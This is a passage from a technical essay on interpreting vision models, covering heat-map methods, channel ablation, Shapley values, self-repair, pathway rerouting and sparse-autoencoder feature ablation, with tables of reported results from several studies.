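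The scored region may have affected this result. Talies and colleagues averaged the logit over the entire output, but the labelled crack tip in their validation data covers only 3 by 3 pixels on a 256 by 256 grid, so the average comes almost entirely from background. Grad-CAM used the same average and still did well, so the region alone can't explain the result. But the average was probably negative, and if the code divided by it, as the original formula does, only Ablation-CAM's weights would have changed sign. Scoring only the predicted tip would show whether the region mattered.

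### Comparing heat maps with human gaze

Another way to judge a heat map is to compare it with eye-tracking data showing where people look. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* for three image classifiers: the convolutional network ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-Base, and ViM-Base, a Vision Mamba model, which processes image patches in sequence and updates an internal state. They trained the models on labels alone and used the eye-tracking data only for the comparison.

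The gaze data came from 25 non-experts who had to tell bird species apart, one radiologist who read 1,083 chest X-rays, and 20 people who looked freely at 120 photographs of faces. For ResNet-50, the researchers made heat maps with Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM. For the other two models, they used versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network and divides it among the inputs.

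They rescaled every heat map and gaze map to add up to 1. In the table, the first number is the Jensen-Shannon similarity, which is 0 for maps with no overlap and 1 for identical ones. The second is the pixel-by-pixel correlation between the two maps' brightness. All results are for test images.

| Model and method | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.61 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.15 | 0.62 / 0.68 |
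| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.57 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.35 | 0.63 / 0.71 |
| ResNet-50, Ablation-CAM | 0.60 / 0.74 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.62 / 0.68 |
| ViT-Base, relevance propagation | 0.54 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.16 | 0.54 / 0.46 |
| ViM-Base, relevance propagation | 0.34 / 0.13 | 0.82 / −0.01 | 0.36 / −0.11 |

Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM nearly tie on birds and faces. On X-rays, the similarity for ResNet-50 ranges from 0.55 to 0.74 depending on the method, although the network and its predictions are the same in all three rows. The transformer and the Mamba model each use a different method of their own, so the differences between the three models are hard to attribute to the models themselves.

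The Mamba model's maps overlap most with the radiologist's gaze, but their brightness does not correlate with it. Stefani and colleagues take this to mean that the maps cover the right region with the wrong intensities. A map spread almost evenly over the image could produce both results if the radiologist's gaze was also widely spread. The Mamba model was also the least accurate on X-rays, at 63.6%, compared with 81.3% for the transformer. When the researchers trained the transformer with its pre-trained layers frozen, its maps' similarity to gaze rose from 0.48 to 0.65, while its accuracy fell to 73.8%.

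Agreement with a radiologist's gaze also doesn't prove that a heat map shows what the model relies on. Suppose a classifier detects pneumonia from a hospital's text label in the corner of the X-ray. A correct heat map would highlight the label and fail to match the radiologist's gaze, while a map that always highlighted the lungs would match it and hide the problem. Stefani and colleagues say they don't rank a method higher just because its maps resemble human attention.

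The same goes for agreement with an object's outline. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the brightest region of each Grad-CAM map, and the top label or its box was wrong for 56.5% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 61.1% for a method based on pixel gradients. This makes Grad-CAM useful for finding objects without training on boxes. But for SAM, a heat map that just copied the predicted mask would match the outline as well as the mask does, without containing any information about the channels.

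Talies and colleagues deliberately trained crack-tip networks to produce misleading heat maps, using an extra penalty that pushed the Grad-CAM++ maps towards a small square in the bottom right corner. The maps moved towards the square, though they matched it less closely than they matched targets based on the stress around the crack. The networks segmented no worse than ordinary ones, with an average loss of 0.70 compared with 0.72. The deletion test detected a problem, with its score worsening from 0.47 to 0.59 (lower is better).

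### What a bright region means

Ablation-CAM gives each channel one weight for the whole image. It therefore highlights places where an important channel is active, even those that don't affect the output. If the toy classifier's score depended only on channel A's value at the bottom left, removing A would lower the score, but the heat map would still be brightest at the top left.

Grad-CAM has the same weakness because it averages the gradients over the image. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) cites a classifier for collapsed lungs whose Grad-CAM map suggested that it used the heart. The paper's alternative for segmentation skips the averaging and multiplies each value by its own gradient.

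In SAM, this could happen when the user clicks on one of two dogs. A channel that is active on both dogs will make both bright in the heat map, even if the mask depends only on the channel's values over the clicked dog. To check, the experimenter can zero the channel over the other dog alone and rerun the decoder. If the logits in the scored region stay the same, the channel's values over that dog don't affect this mask.

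Even a correct bright spot doesn't show what the channels there represent. Channels for fur, for anything brown and for the inside of any object would all produce the same bright spot on a brown dog. Telling them apart requires other photographs, such as one of a brown sofa or a white dog, as with the "semantic" channel that Long and colleagues described.

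## Removing channels in groups

Ablation-CAM and the ranking of SAM's 256 channels both remove one channel at a time. This works if each channel contributes to the output separately. But if channels depend on each other or can compensate for each other's removal, the results of removing them singly can be badly misleading.

Take a network whose output depends on two channels, a and b, which both have the value 1. Ablation sets a channel to 0. In one version of the network the output is the larger of the two values, and in the other it is the smaller:

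| Channels left in place | max(a, b) | min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only a | 1 | 0 |
| Only b | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If two channels both equal 1 and the output is their maximum, removing either one changes nothing, because the other still supplies the 1. Single removals therefore make both channels look unimportant, even though removing both reduces the output to 0. If the output is instead their minimum, removing either channel reduces it from 1 to 0. Each channel then appears to account for the whole output, and the two effects add up to 2 even though the output was only 1.

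A mask can behave in both ways even if the logit is a plain sum. Suppose a pixel's logit is a + b − 0.5, where channels a and b each contribute 1. Removing one channel lowers the logit from 1.5 to 0.5, which keeps the pixel in the mask, and removing both lowers it to −0.5, which drops the pixel. If the network subtracts 1.5 instead of 0.5, removing either channel is enough to drop the pixel. The channels don't interact in the logit in either case. Measuring logits therefore removes the interactions that come from the cut-off, but not those that arise inside SAM's decoder.

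### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value divides the output among the channels in a way that takes interactions into account. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to share a group's reward fairly among its members. For a network, imagine starting with every channel removed and restoring them one by one in a random order. A channel's Shapley value is the average amount by which restoring it raises the output, over all possible orders. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ channels and $V(S)$ for the output when only the channels in $S$ are in place,

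$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

Two channels can be restored in two orders. With max, the first channel restored raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each channel comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. With min, the first channel adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each value is again 0.5. In both cases, the values add up to the full output of 1.

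Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four requirements. The values must add up to the difference between the output with all channels and the output with none. A channel that never changes the output must get zero, and two interchangeable channels must get the same value. If the output measure is the sum of two measures, such as the results on two photographs, a channel's value must be the sum of its values for each.

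However, the Shapley value is 0.5 for both max and min, so it doesn't distinguish two channels that back each other up from two that only work together. The effect of removing both channels does distinguish them, because it is 1 more than the sum of the two single effects for max and 1 less for min. SAM's embedding has 32,640 pairs of channels, so testing them all for one prompt would take about 27 minutes at 50 milliseconds per decoder run. This would still miss three channels that back each other up, because removing any two leaves the third.

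Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for a layer of this size, because 256 channels have 2²⁵⁶ possible subsets. Averaging over a random sample of channel orders gives an estimate. Each order takes about 256 decoder runs, and a thousand orders would take about three and a half hours for one prompt.

### Shapley values in image classifiers

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated Shapley values for Inception-v3, a large image classifier with 17,216 filters before its final layer. They replaced each removed filter's output with its mean and divided the network's accuracy among the filters. They sampled random removal orders and took two shortcuts. They skipped the rest of an order once accuracy had collapsed, and they stopped sampling a filter once it was fairly clear whether it belonged in the top 100. On a smaller network, the second shortcut reduced the samples needed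 per filter from around 100,000 to under 10,000 in most cases.

Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing 30 lowered it to chance, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ten filters are only 0.06% of the total, so a ranking that accounts for interactions can find a small group of filters that the network needs to stay accurate.

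Comparing the Shapley ranking with a ranking by single removals tests more directly whether the extra computation is worthwhile. Ghorbani and Zou ranked filters for four classes, including zebras and dumbbells, and removed the top ones from each ranking. Accuracy on the class fell faster with the Shapley ranking than with the single-removal ranking. Four classes is a small sample, though, and missing just a few backup filters would be enough to make the single-removal ranking do worse.

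They also trained a network to recognise gender from faces, using dropout on whole channels. This should make the channels more redundant, and the network did withstand removals better than one trained normally, but removing its top 30 filters still destroyed its performance. In the normally trained network, some filters had negative values when scored by their contribution to accuracy on a more balanced set of faces. Removing those filters raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%.

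*Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (Jung and Oh, 2021) applies the same idea to heat maps. Jung and Oh point out that Ablation-CAM's weights needn't add up to the drop in the class score when all the channels are removed. In the example above, the drops from single removals add up to 0 for max and 2 for min, while the total drop is 1 in both cases. Their method, LIFT-CAM, estimates the Shapley values from a single backward pass. It compares each activation with a reference value of zero and divides the change in the score among the channels, so the weights add up to the total change.

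To see how much this matters, they estimated Shapley values for VGG16 from 10,000 random orders and compared each method's weights with them. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the weights have the same proportions:

| Weights | ImageNet | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 0.404 | 0.441 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 0.888 | 0.908 |
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 0.918 | 0.924 |

Single removals come surprisingly close to the Shapley values here. The wrong total matters only if interactions distort some channels' weights more than others, because multiplying every weight by the same factor doesn't change the pattern of a heat map. That uneven distortion seems to happen more on VOC than on ImageNet. When Jung and Oh kept only the highlighted parts of the image, VGG16's confidence on VOC fell by an average of 25.5% with Ablation-CAM and 16.7% with Shapley values from 100 orders. On ImageNet,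 it fell by 29.4% and 27.5%.

These channels are in the last convolutional layer, with little computation between them and the class score. SAM's embedding still passes through two decoder layers with attention, so removing channels one at a time may be a worse approximation in SAM.

### Compensation by later layers

In the max example, channel b already has the value 1 before anyone removes channel a. In a deep network, the layers after the removed part can also limit the damage by changing their activity. Researchers call this compensation or self-repair.

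*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this compensation in a language model with 32 layers. When an attention layer was removed, later attention layers contributed more to the model's answer, and some later layers that had been counteracting the answer did so less. The effect was clearest for removals at layer 23, where compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in how the later layers' contributions changed. The removals still affected the output, but much less than they would have without compensation. The model was trained without dropout, so it hadn't learned to compensate from missing activations during training.

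"Repair" may be the wrong word for some of this, because a later neuron can partly offset a removal while following the same rule as before. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to a score and a later one always subtracts 0.4 times that amount, so the score is 10 − 4 = 6. Removing the first neuron lowers the score by 6 rather than 10, because the second then subtracts nothing.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later units usually respond to an ablation by a fixed rule rather than switching on as emergency backups. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, found the one or two neurons that carried most of the judgement, and weakened their signal in steps instead of deleting it. A backup should do nothing until the signal has weakened to some point, while a unit with a fixed rule should respond in proportion. Of the 81 later units they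 examined, 68 responded reliably, with 52 opposing the original signal and 16 reinforcing it. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two strengths in between fairly well (an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model).

As Ahmad and colleagues note, this shows that the response is smooth, but another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. They also picked units connected to words for truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about language models in general. Whichever explanation is right, an ablation effect of 6 correctly measures how much the score depends on the first neuron, but underestimates the neuron's direct contribution of 10 points.

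The evidence from vision models is less direct. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks. Replacing one block's output with its mean lowered accuracy by an average of 0.11 to 0.34 points, depending on the model's size. Replacing the outputs of all blocks of one type together lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the individual losses. At that rate, if replacing each of six blocks alone lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, replacing all six together would reduce it by about 7 to 15 points.

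A larger disturbance might do disproportionately more damage, whatever information it removes. To check, Kousar and Zia calculated how each ablation changes the network's activity, shuffled that change across the channels and applied the shuffled version instead. The shuffled disturbance has the same size and enters at the same place, but no longer matches what the block computed. For whole groups, the shuffled disturbances compounded much less than the real ones, so size alone doesn't explain the extra loss. For pairs of neighbouring blocks, size explained most of the extra loss, as long as the control preserved the relation between the two disturbances.

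So these blocks seem able to substitute for each other. The experiment doesn't show whether later blocks change their activity to compensate when a block is removed or whether several blocks already had the same information. It also tested whole blocks in a classifier, and there seems to be no comparable test of single channels in SAM.

The shuffling test also showed that the damage from a single removal can be misleading. In the smallest MambaVision model, the shuffled disturbances did almost exactly as much damage on average as the real ones, so the small losses mostly reflected how sensitive the network was at that point. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, removing a real block did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled version. A similar control for SAM would measure how an ablation changes channel 19, for example, and add that change to a randomly chosen channel instead. If this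 damages the mask just as much, the original effect is weak evidence about the information in channel 19.

### When an explanation uses different channels

Removing groups of channels can also test a heat map. A high score on the insertion test, which reveals the pixels under the brightest parts of the map first, shows that those pixels are enough to produce the prediction. But they might produce it through different channels from the ones the network used on the full photograph, which Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call pathway rerouting. Their test for it has four steps:

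1. Run the classifier on the full photograph and record the probability of its top class.
2. Zero the channel in a late layer whose removal lowers this probability most. Leave it at zero, find the next most damaging channel, and continue until the probability has fallen to half or less.
3. Run the insertion test on the heat map as usual and record the average probability, $A$.
4. Repeat the insertion test with the chosen channels at zero throughout and record the new average, $A_{-S}$.

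The result is the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{A_{-S}}{A}.$$

If removing the chosen channels lowers an insertion score from 0.5 to 0.2, ρ is 0.4, so 40% of the score remains. A ρ near 1 means that the heat map's pixels produce the prediction even without those channels.

To show that rerouting can happen, Zhang and McMillan built a method that adjusts a heat map to get the highest possible insertion score. They call it Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO). In a second version, a filter called ClipGrad blocks adjustments that would push the network's activity further from its values on the original photograph. The table compares both with Grad-CAM and with Integrated Gradients, which adds up pixel gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph:

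| Method | Insertion score, VGG16 | ρ, VGG16 | Insertion score, ResNet50 | ρ, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 | 0.357 | 0.154 | 0.335 |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |
| Unconstrained EQO | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |

Unconstrained EQO has by far the best insertion scores, but removing the channels behind the original prediction leaves about 80% of its score. Given a completely black picture, it blended the black with the test's neutral background colour to draw patterns that made VGG16 predict a requested class in 94.7% of attempts. With ClipGrad, the figure was 0.1%. A high insertion score can therefore come from a pattern unrelated to the photograph.

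To test whether zeroing that many channels would damage the insertion score regardless of which ones were chosen, Zhang and McMillan zeroed random sets of the same size for each image. On VGG16, the only network with this control, ρ was about 0.995 for every method. The number of removed channels therefore can't explain Grad-CAM's 0.388, so the choice of channels must matter.

However, the control doesn't match the amount of activity removed. Many of VGG16's channels are at or near zero for any given photograph, so zeroing a random set may remove little activity. A stricter comparison would zero random channels with activity similar to that of the chosen ones, much like the shuffled disturbances in MambaVision.

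A low ρ is also easier to achieve than it looks. The whole photograph is visible by the end of the insertion test, and the chosen channels are those whose removal at least halves the probability on that photograph. Any heat map that restores the prediction in the usual way should therefore lose a good part of its score when those channels are removed. Integrated Gradients has a lower ρ than Grad-CAM on both networks, even though its insertion scores are very poor. The ratio can be used to detect rerouting, but judging whether an explanation is good also requires the insertion score.

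A high ρ can be ambiguous too, because the search for channels is greedy and can miss backups. Suppose the output is c + max(a, b), with c = 1.2 and a = b = 1. Removing c lowers the output from 2.2 to 1, less than half its original value, so the search stops. A heat map that works through a and b would then have a high ρ, although the network also used those channels on the original photograph. The channel-copying search on SAM had a similar weakness. The black pictures are separate evidence of rerouting for unconstrained EQO. Its ρ on VGG16 stayed between 0.73 and 0.92 across three layers and three stopping points, compared with 0.25 to 0.61 for Grad-CAM.

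A version for SAM could remove channels greedily until the average logit inside the mask has halved. Finding 20 channels this way takes 4,930 decoder runs, or about four minutes. The experimenter could then keep those channels at zero and replace the click with a box. If the original mask returned, the decoder would have a second way to produce the mask, which it didn't use with the click.

### One transistor at a time

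Even a complete and reliable list of damaging removals might not explain how a system works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers understand this chip at every level, so Jonas and Kording could check their conclusions against how it actually works.

They used a simulation of all 3,510 of the chip's main transistors and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still got far enough to draw its first picture:

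| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

The chip's transistors form simple circuits, such as ones that add two binary digits, and every program uses these circuits in its own way. A fault in one transistor may stop Donkey Kong and spare another game because only Donkey Kong happens to need that circuit, in that state, before its first picture. That doesn't make it a "Donkey Kong transistor", and the list of "specific" transistors would probably change with a different set of games.

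The results also don't show how the parts fit together. The chip works by fetching an instruction from memory, decoding it, sending numbers to an arithmetic unit and storing the result, but neither the four counts nor the full list behind them points to that cycle. Recording activity instead of disabling parts could also mislead. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though they knew that none of the five they present was directly involved in setting it.

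The argument predates this experiment. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's story about a radio. In it, a biologist removes one transistor from each of a hundred radios, hears a buzz and concludes that the transistor is necessary for normal sound, while an engineer traces the connections and draws a circuit diagram.

One objection is that a processor is a poor model of a brain, which is noisy, has many kinds of cells and evolved rather than being designed. Jonas and Kording accept these differences and warn against generalising too freely. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it has one type of transistor, behaves predictably and lets researchers run any experiment.

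Ablation suits artificial networks better than the chip because training can give a channel a stable connection to something in the image, while a transistor in an adder has no such connection to anything in Donkey Kong. The snow and mountain channels that Bau and colleagues removed are examples. Those results are much better evidence for a channel's role than the failure of one game out of three is for a transistor's, though they still don't show how the network combines snow and mountains into a decision.

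The chip experiment was also deliberately crude. Starting a game involves many computations at once, and Jonas and Kording checked only whether a picture appeared. They say they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they had controlled the program and made the chip repeat a single operation. Experimenters have some of that control with SAM, because they can change the prompt while keeping the image embedding the same.

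## Removing learned features instead of channels

Ablation-CAM, Shapley values and the ranking of SAM's 256 channels all work by removing channels. But one channel can respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) attributes this to superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have units by giving each feature its own direction, a fixed pattern of values across the channels.

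Two channels can represent three features this way:

```
            channel 1   channel 2
feature A      1.00        0.00
feature B     -0.50        0.87
feature C     -0.50       -0.87
```

If only feature B is present, with a strength of 4, the channels hold about −2 and 3.5. Zeroing either channel leaves part of B in the other. Zeroing channel 1 also disturbs A and C wherever they occur.

### The same information on different axes

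The problem can arise even when there are as many channels as features. Take a toy network that segments a smooth cup on a gravel path. At each pixel it represents two features, "inside an object" ($f_1$) and "rough texture" ($f_2$), and the mask logit is $f_1 - 1$. In an aligned version of the network, channel 1 holds $f_1$ and channel 2 holds $f_2$. In a rotated version, the axes have turned by 45 degrees, so the channels hold

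$$c_1 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad c_2 = \frac{f_2 - f_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The rotated network computes the logit as $(c_1 - c_2)/\sqrt{2} - 1$, which is $f_1 - 1$ again. The two networks therefore agree on every image, and their channels contain the same information. The table gives the logits for a cup pixel with features (4, 0) and a gravel pixel with features (0, 4):

| Channel set to zero | Aligned, cup | Aligned, gravel | Rotated, cup | Rotated, gravel |
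|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Channel 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Channel 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

In the aligned network, removing channel 1 makes the cup disappear from the mask, and removing channel 2 has no effect. In the rotated network, the cup stays in the mask when either channel is removed alone, so neither seems essential. Removing channel 2 from the rotated network also adds the gravel to the mask, although rough texture does not affect the original logit. A ranking of channels therefore depends on the axes as well as on what the network computes.

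### When single channels do mean something

Rotating the axes leaves the output unchanged only if the next step can undo the rotation. Multiplying the channels by a weight matrix can do this, because different weights can compensate for the rotation, but an operation that treats each channel separately usually can't.

The most common such operation is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. On the cup pixel, the aligned network's values of 4 and 0 pass through ReLU unchanged. The rotated network's values of 2.8 and −2.8 become 2.8 and 0, and its logit falls from 3 to 1. Because the two networks now compute different outputs, training can favor some axes over others. Max pooling and dropout on whole channels also depend on the choice of axes.

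The classifiers with channels for waterfalls and snow all use ReLU. Zhou and colleagues' rotation control also fits this account, because removing a random mixture of channels did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a real channel.

There is less reason to expect a channel of SAM's image embedding, such as channel 19, to stand for one thing than to expect it of a channel in VGG-16. SAM has no ReLU between the encoder's last convolution and the decoder's attention layers, which start by multiplying the embedding by weight matrices. The layer normalisation in between multiplies each channel by its own learned weight, but this is a much milder constraint than a ReLU. Repeating the rotation control on SAM would test whether its channels are special, and would take 256 decoder runs per rotation and prompt. If the random mixtures had effects as large and as specific as the real channels,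 they are not.

### Ablation with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that looks for useful directions. Its encoder takes the vector $x$ of channel values at one location and computes a strength $z_k \geq 0$ for each of many features, usually far more than there are channels. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_k z_k d_k,$$

where $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$ and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises

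$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k.$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the features' total strength, which pushes most features to zero at any given location. The SAE learns its features without labels, and researchers name each one afterwards by looking at the image patches where it is strongest.

To ablate a feature, the experimenter does the following:

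1. Run the network up to the chosen layer and take the vector $x$ at each location.
2. Encode each $x$ into feature strengths.
3. Set the strength of one feature to zero, either at a single location or everywhere.
4. Decode the edited strengths into channel values.
5. Put these values in place of the originals, run the remaining layers and measure the change in the output.

Zero is a more natural replacement value here than in SAM's embedding, because a feature's strength can't go below zero and is meant to be zero most of the time.

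Decoding causes a different problem, since the rebuilt vector differs from the original even if the experimenter removes nothing. Suppose features A and B from the first example are both present with a strength of 4, so the channels hold 2 and 3.5, and an SAE has learned the three correct directions. To measure each feature's strength, the SAE multiplies the feature's direction and the vector channel by channel, adds up the products and replaces negative results with zero. It finds strengths of 2 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, which decode to 1 and 1.7. After the removal of A, the channels hold −1 and 1.7. Channel 2 has lost half its value entirely because of the reconstruction, since A has no component in that channel.

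An experimenter can correct for this by comparing the ablated output with the output from an unedited reconstruction. Another option is to add the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, back to the decoded vector. The edited vector is then

$$x' = x - z_k d_k,$$

so only the feature's contribution is missing. (Zeroing a channel has the same form, with the channel's axis as the direction and its value as the strength.) However, neither correction restores what the SAE failed to detect. Feature A really had a strength of 4, and the ablation removes only 2. The remainder stays in the error, so the measured effect may be too small.

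### Aircraft parts in a classifier

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) tested SAE features in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network fine-tuned to recognise 70 families of aircraft. The network classified 92.2% of the test images correctly. Its last stage has 768 channels on a 7 by 7 grid. The SAE had 8,192 features and reproduced 99.78% of the variance in that stage's activity.

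Sharma chose eight features with a recognisable theme, such as landing gear, old cockpits or the windows of business jets, and tested each on the 50 image patches where it was strongest. For comparison, Sharma also removed random features and blurred parts of the photographs. The margin in the table is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class:

| Change | Drop in correct logit | Drop in margin | Predictions changed |
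|---|---|---|---|
| Feature removed at its strongest location | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0% |
| Feature removed at all 49 locations | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |
| Random feature removed at all 49 locations | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0% |
| Feature's strongest patch blurred | 0.478 | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| 3 by 3 patches around it blurred | 4.503 | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Random 3 by 3 patches blurred | 1.074 | 1.106 | 4.5% |

The drops from removing features are relative to an unedited reconstruction, so the reconstruction error doesn't inflate them.

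Removing the feature at a single location had a tiny effect partly because ConvNeXt averages the 49 locations before it classifies the image, which dilutes any change at one of them. Removing the feature everywhere had about 14 times the effect, so most of its contribution came from outside its strongest location.

Sharma concludes that the features point to relevant parts of the image but no single one determines the classification. That seems right for these eight features, but the contrast with blurring is exaggerated. A 3 by 3 block is almost a fifth of the image, and blurring it damages every feature in it. Removing all the features that are active in those nine locations would be a fairer comparison. The random control has the same weakness as the one for VGG16's channels, because a randomly chosen feature is often already zero.

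The effects of removing each of the eight features also varied widely. Removing one that responded to the wings and engines of the Boeing 747 had the largest effect, lowering the correct logit by 0.237 and the margin by 0.352. Removing the feature for airliner windows lowered the logit by 0.074 but the margin by only 0.016, presumably because the competing classes were also airliners with windows. The SAE didn't fully solve the problem of mixed responses. For example, features for landing gear sometimes responded to engines.

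### Removing the sand from a segmentation map

A segmentation network labels each location separately, so a local change isn't averaged away. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained a linear segmentation head on the output of the image encoder DINOv2. The head gives each patch one of 151 labels and reached an mIoU of 35.1% on ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes. Their sparse autoencoder (SAE) had 24,576 features and took its input from the eleventh of the encoder's twelve layers. They edited a feature in every patch, added back the SAE's reconstruction error, and ran the last layer and the head on the result.

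Suppressing a feature for sand changed the labels of a beach to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the rest of the scene largely unchanged. Suppressing a feature for paintings likewise removed a framed painting from the map. Without a "bed" feature, the head labelled the pillows "pillow" and the bedspread "table". Suppressing a "car" feature removed the cars and a van.

This is close to what we'd want from an ablation of SAM, with one region changing and its neighbours staying the same. But these are chosen examples, and Stevens and colleagues don't report how often suppression works or how many other pixels it changes on average. Their interface also lets users raise or lower a feature's value, so a suppressed feature may have gone below zero. That would subtract more than the feature was contributing, which no longer counts as ablation.

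### Features against channels

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, compared SAE features with ordinary neurons, which are the equivalent of channels here. They trained SAEs on every layer of three image encoders: a vision transformer (ViT) trained on labelled images, DINOv2 and CLIP. In every layer, people giving blind ratings found the features easier to interpret than the neurons.

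The researchers then used gradients to estimate which units in each layer contributed most to an image's class score. The selected units form a circuit. They measured how much of the score the circuit preserves on its own, and how much the model loses when the circuit's units are replaced with their median values. The table shows both as percentages, averaged over circuits of different sizes and 1,500 ImageNet photographs:

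| Circuit | Measure | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Score preserved | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Features | Score preserved | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Neurons | Score lost without it | 94.2 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| Features | Score lost without it | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.7 |

Keeping only a circuit of SAE features preserves much more of the score than keeping only a circuit of neurons. We would expect this if each feature is spread over many neurons, because a few neurons would then hold only a fragment of each feature. Removing either circuit destroys nearly all of the score, and removing even a random circuit destroys between 78% and 90% of it. If Kim and colleagues had measured only the damage from removal, they would have seen little advantage in using an SAE.

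Noisy gradients may also explain part of the gap in the upper rows. Correcting for the noise raised the ViT's neuron circuits from 26.3% to 61.4% and its feature circuits from 74.2% to 94.1%. Better estimates of importance might improve the neuron circuits further.

Kim and colleagues also used ablation to correct a classifier's reliance on misleading cues. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, so a classifier can learn to treat graffiti as evidence of a freight car. For each of seven classes with such a cue, the researchers traced the circuit for a single photograph, identified the feature for the cue and ablated it. They then measured AUC, the probability that a random photograph of the real object gets a higher class score than a random photograph with only the cue.

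| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | 84.9 | 0.854 |
| With the cue's feature ablated | 84.8 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 84.8 | 0.917 |

Ablating one SAE feature, found from one image, achieved about four fifths of the improvement of SpuFix, an earlier method that analyses all the training images of a class. This is the best evidence here that removing an SAE feature can be useful, because the ablation changed a specific behaviour on many images and left overall accuracy almost intact. Comparing it with ablating the channels most active on graffiti would show whether the SAE was necessary.

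### Do the features belong to the network?

Two SAEs trained on the same layer from different random weights learn different features. If one has a "sand" feature whose removal erases a beach, the other may have no equivalent. Li (2026) tested how often an ablation can be reproduced with a second SAE in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*.

Li studied two layers of DINOv2 and one of SigLIP, an encoder trained on images with text. For each of these three settings, Li trained five SAEs that differed only in their random seed and sampled 128 features from each. A matching procedure paired every sampled feature with one partner in each of the other four SAEs, choosing pairs whose directions agreed as closely as possible overall. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting. Li then ablated the feature and, separately, its partner. If these change the encoder's output by $\delta$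 and $\delta'$, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

with both sums running over 500 images that the SAEs hadn't seen in training. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For instance, a partner that causes the same change at half the size has an error of exactly 0.25 and just passes.

| Encoder and layer | Features in each SAE | Active per location | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
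|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 58% |

These passes aren't due to chance. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners among the sampled features or when the second SAE had random directions.

Features with similar directions don't always have similar effects. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 closest matches failed. Two features can add the same direction to the network's activity but be active on different parts of an image. One SAE may also split a feature into several, but this doesn't explain most of the failures. When Li replaced the partner with a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features, the number of passing pairs rose only from 304 to 345.

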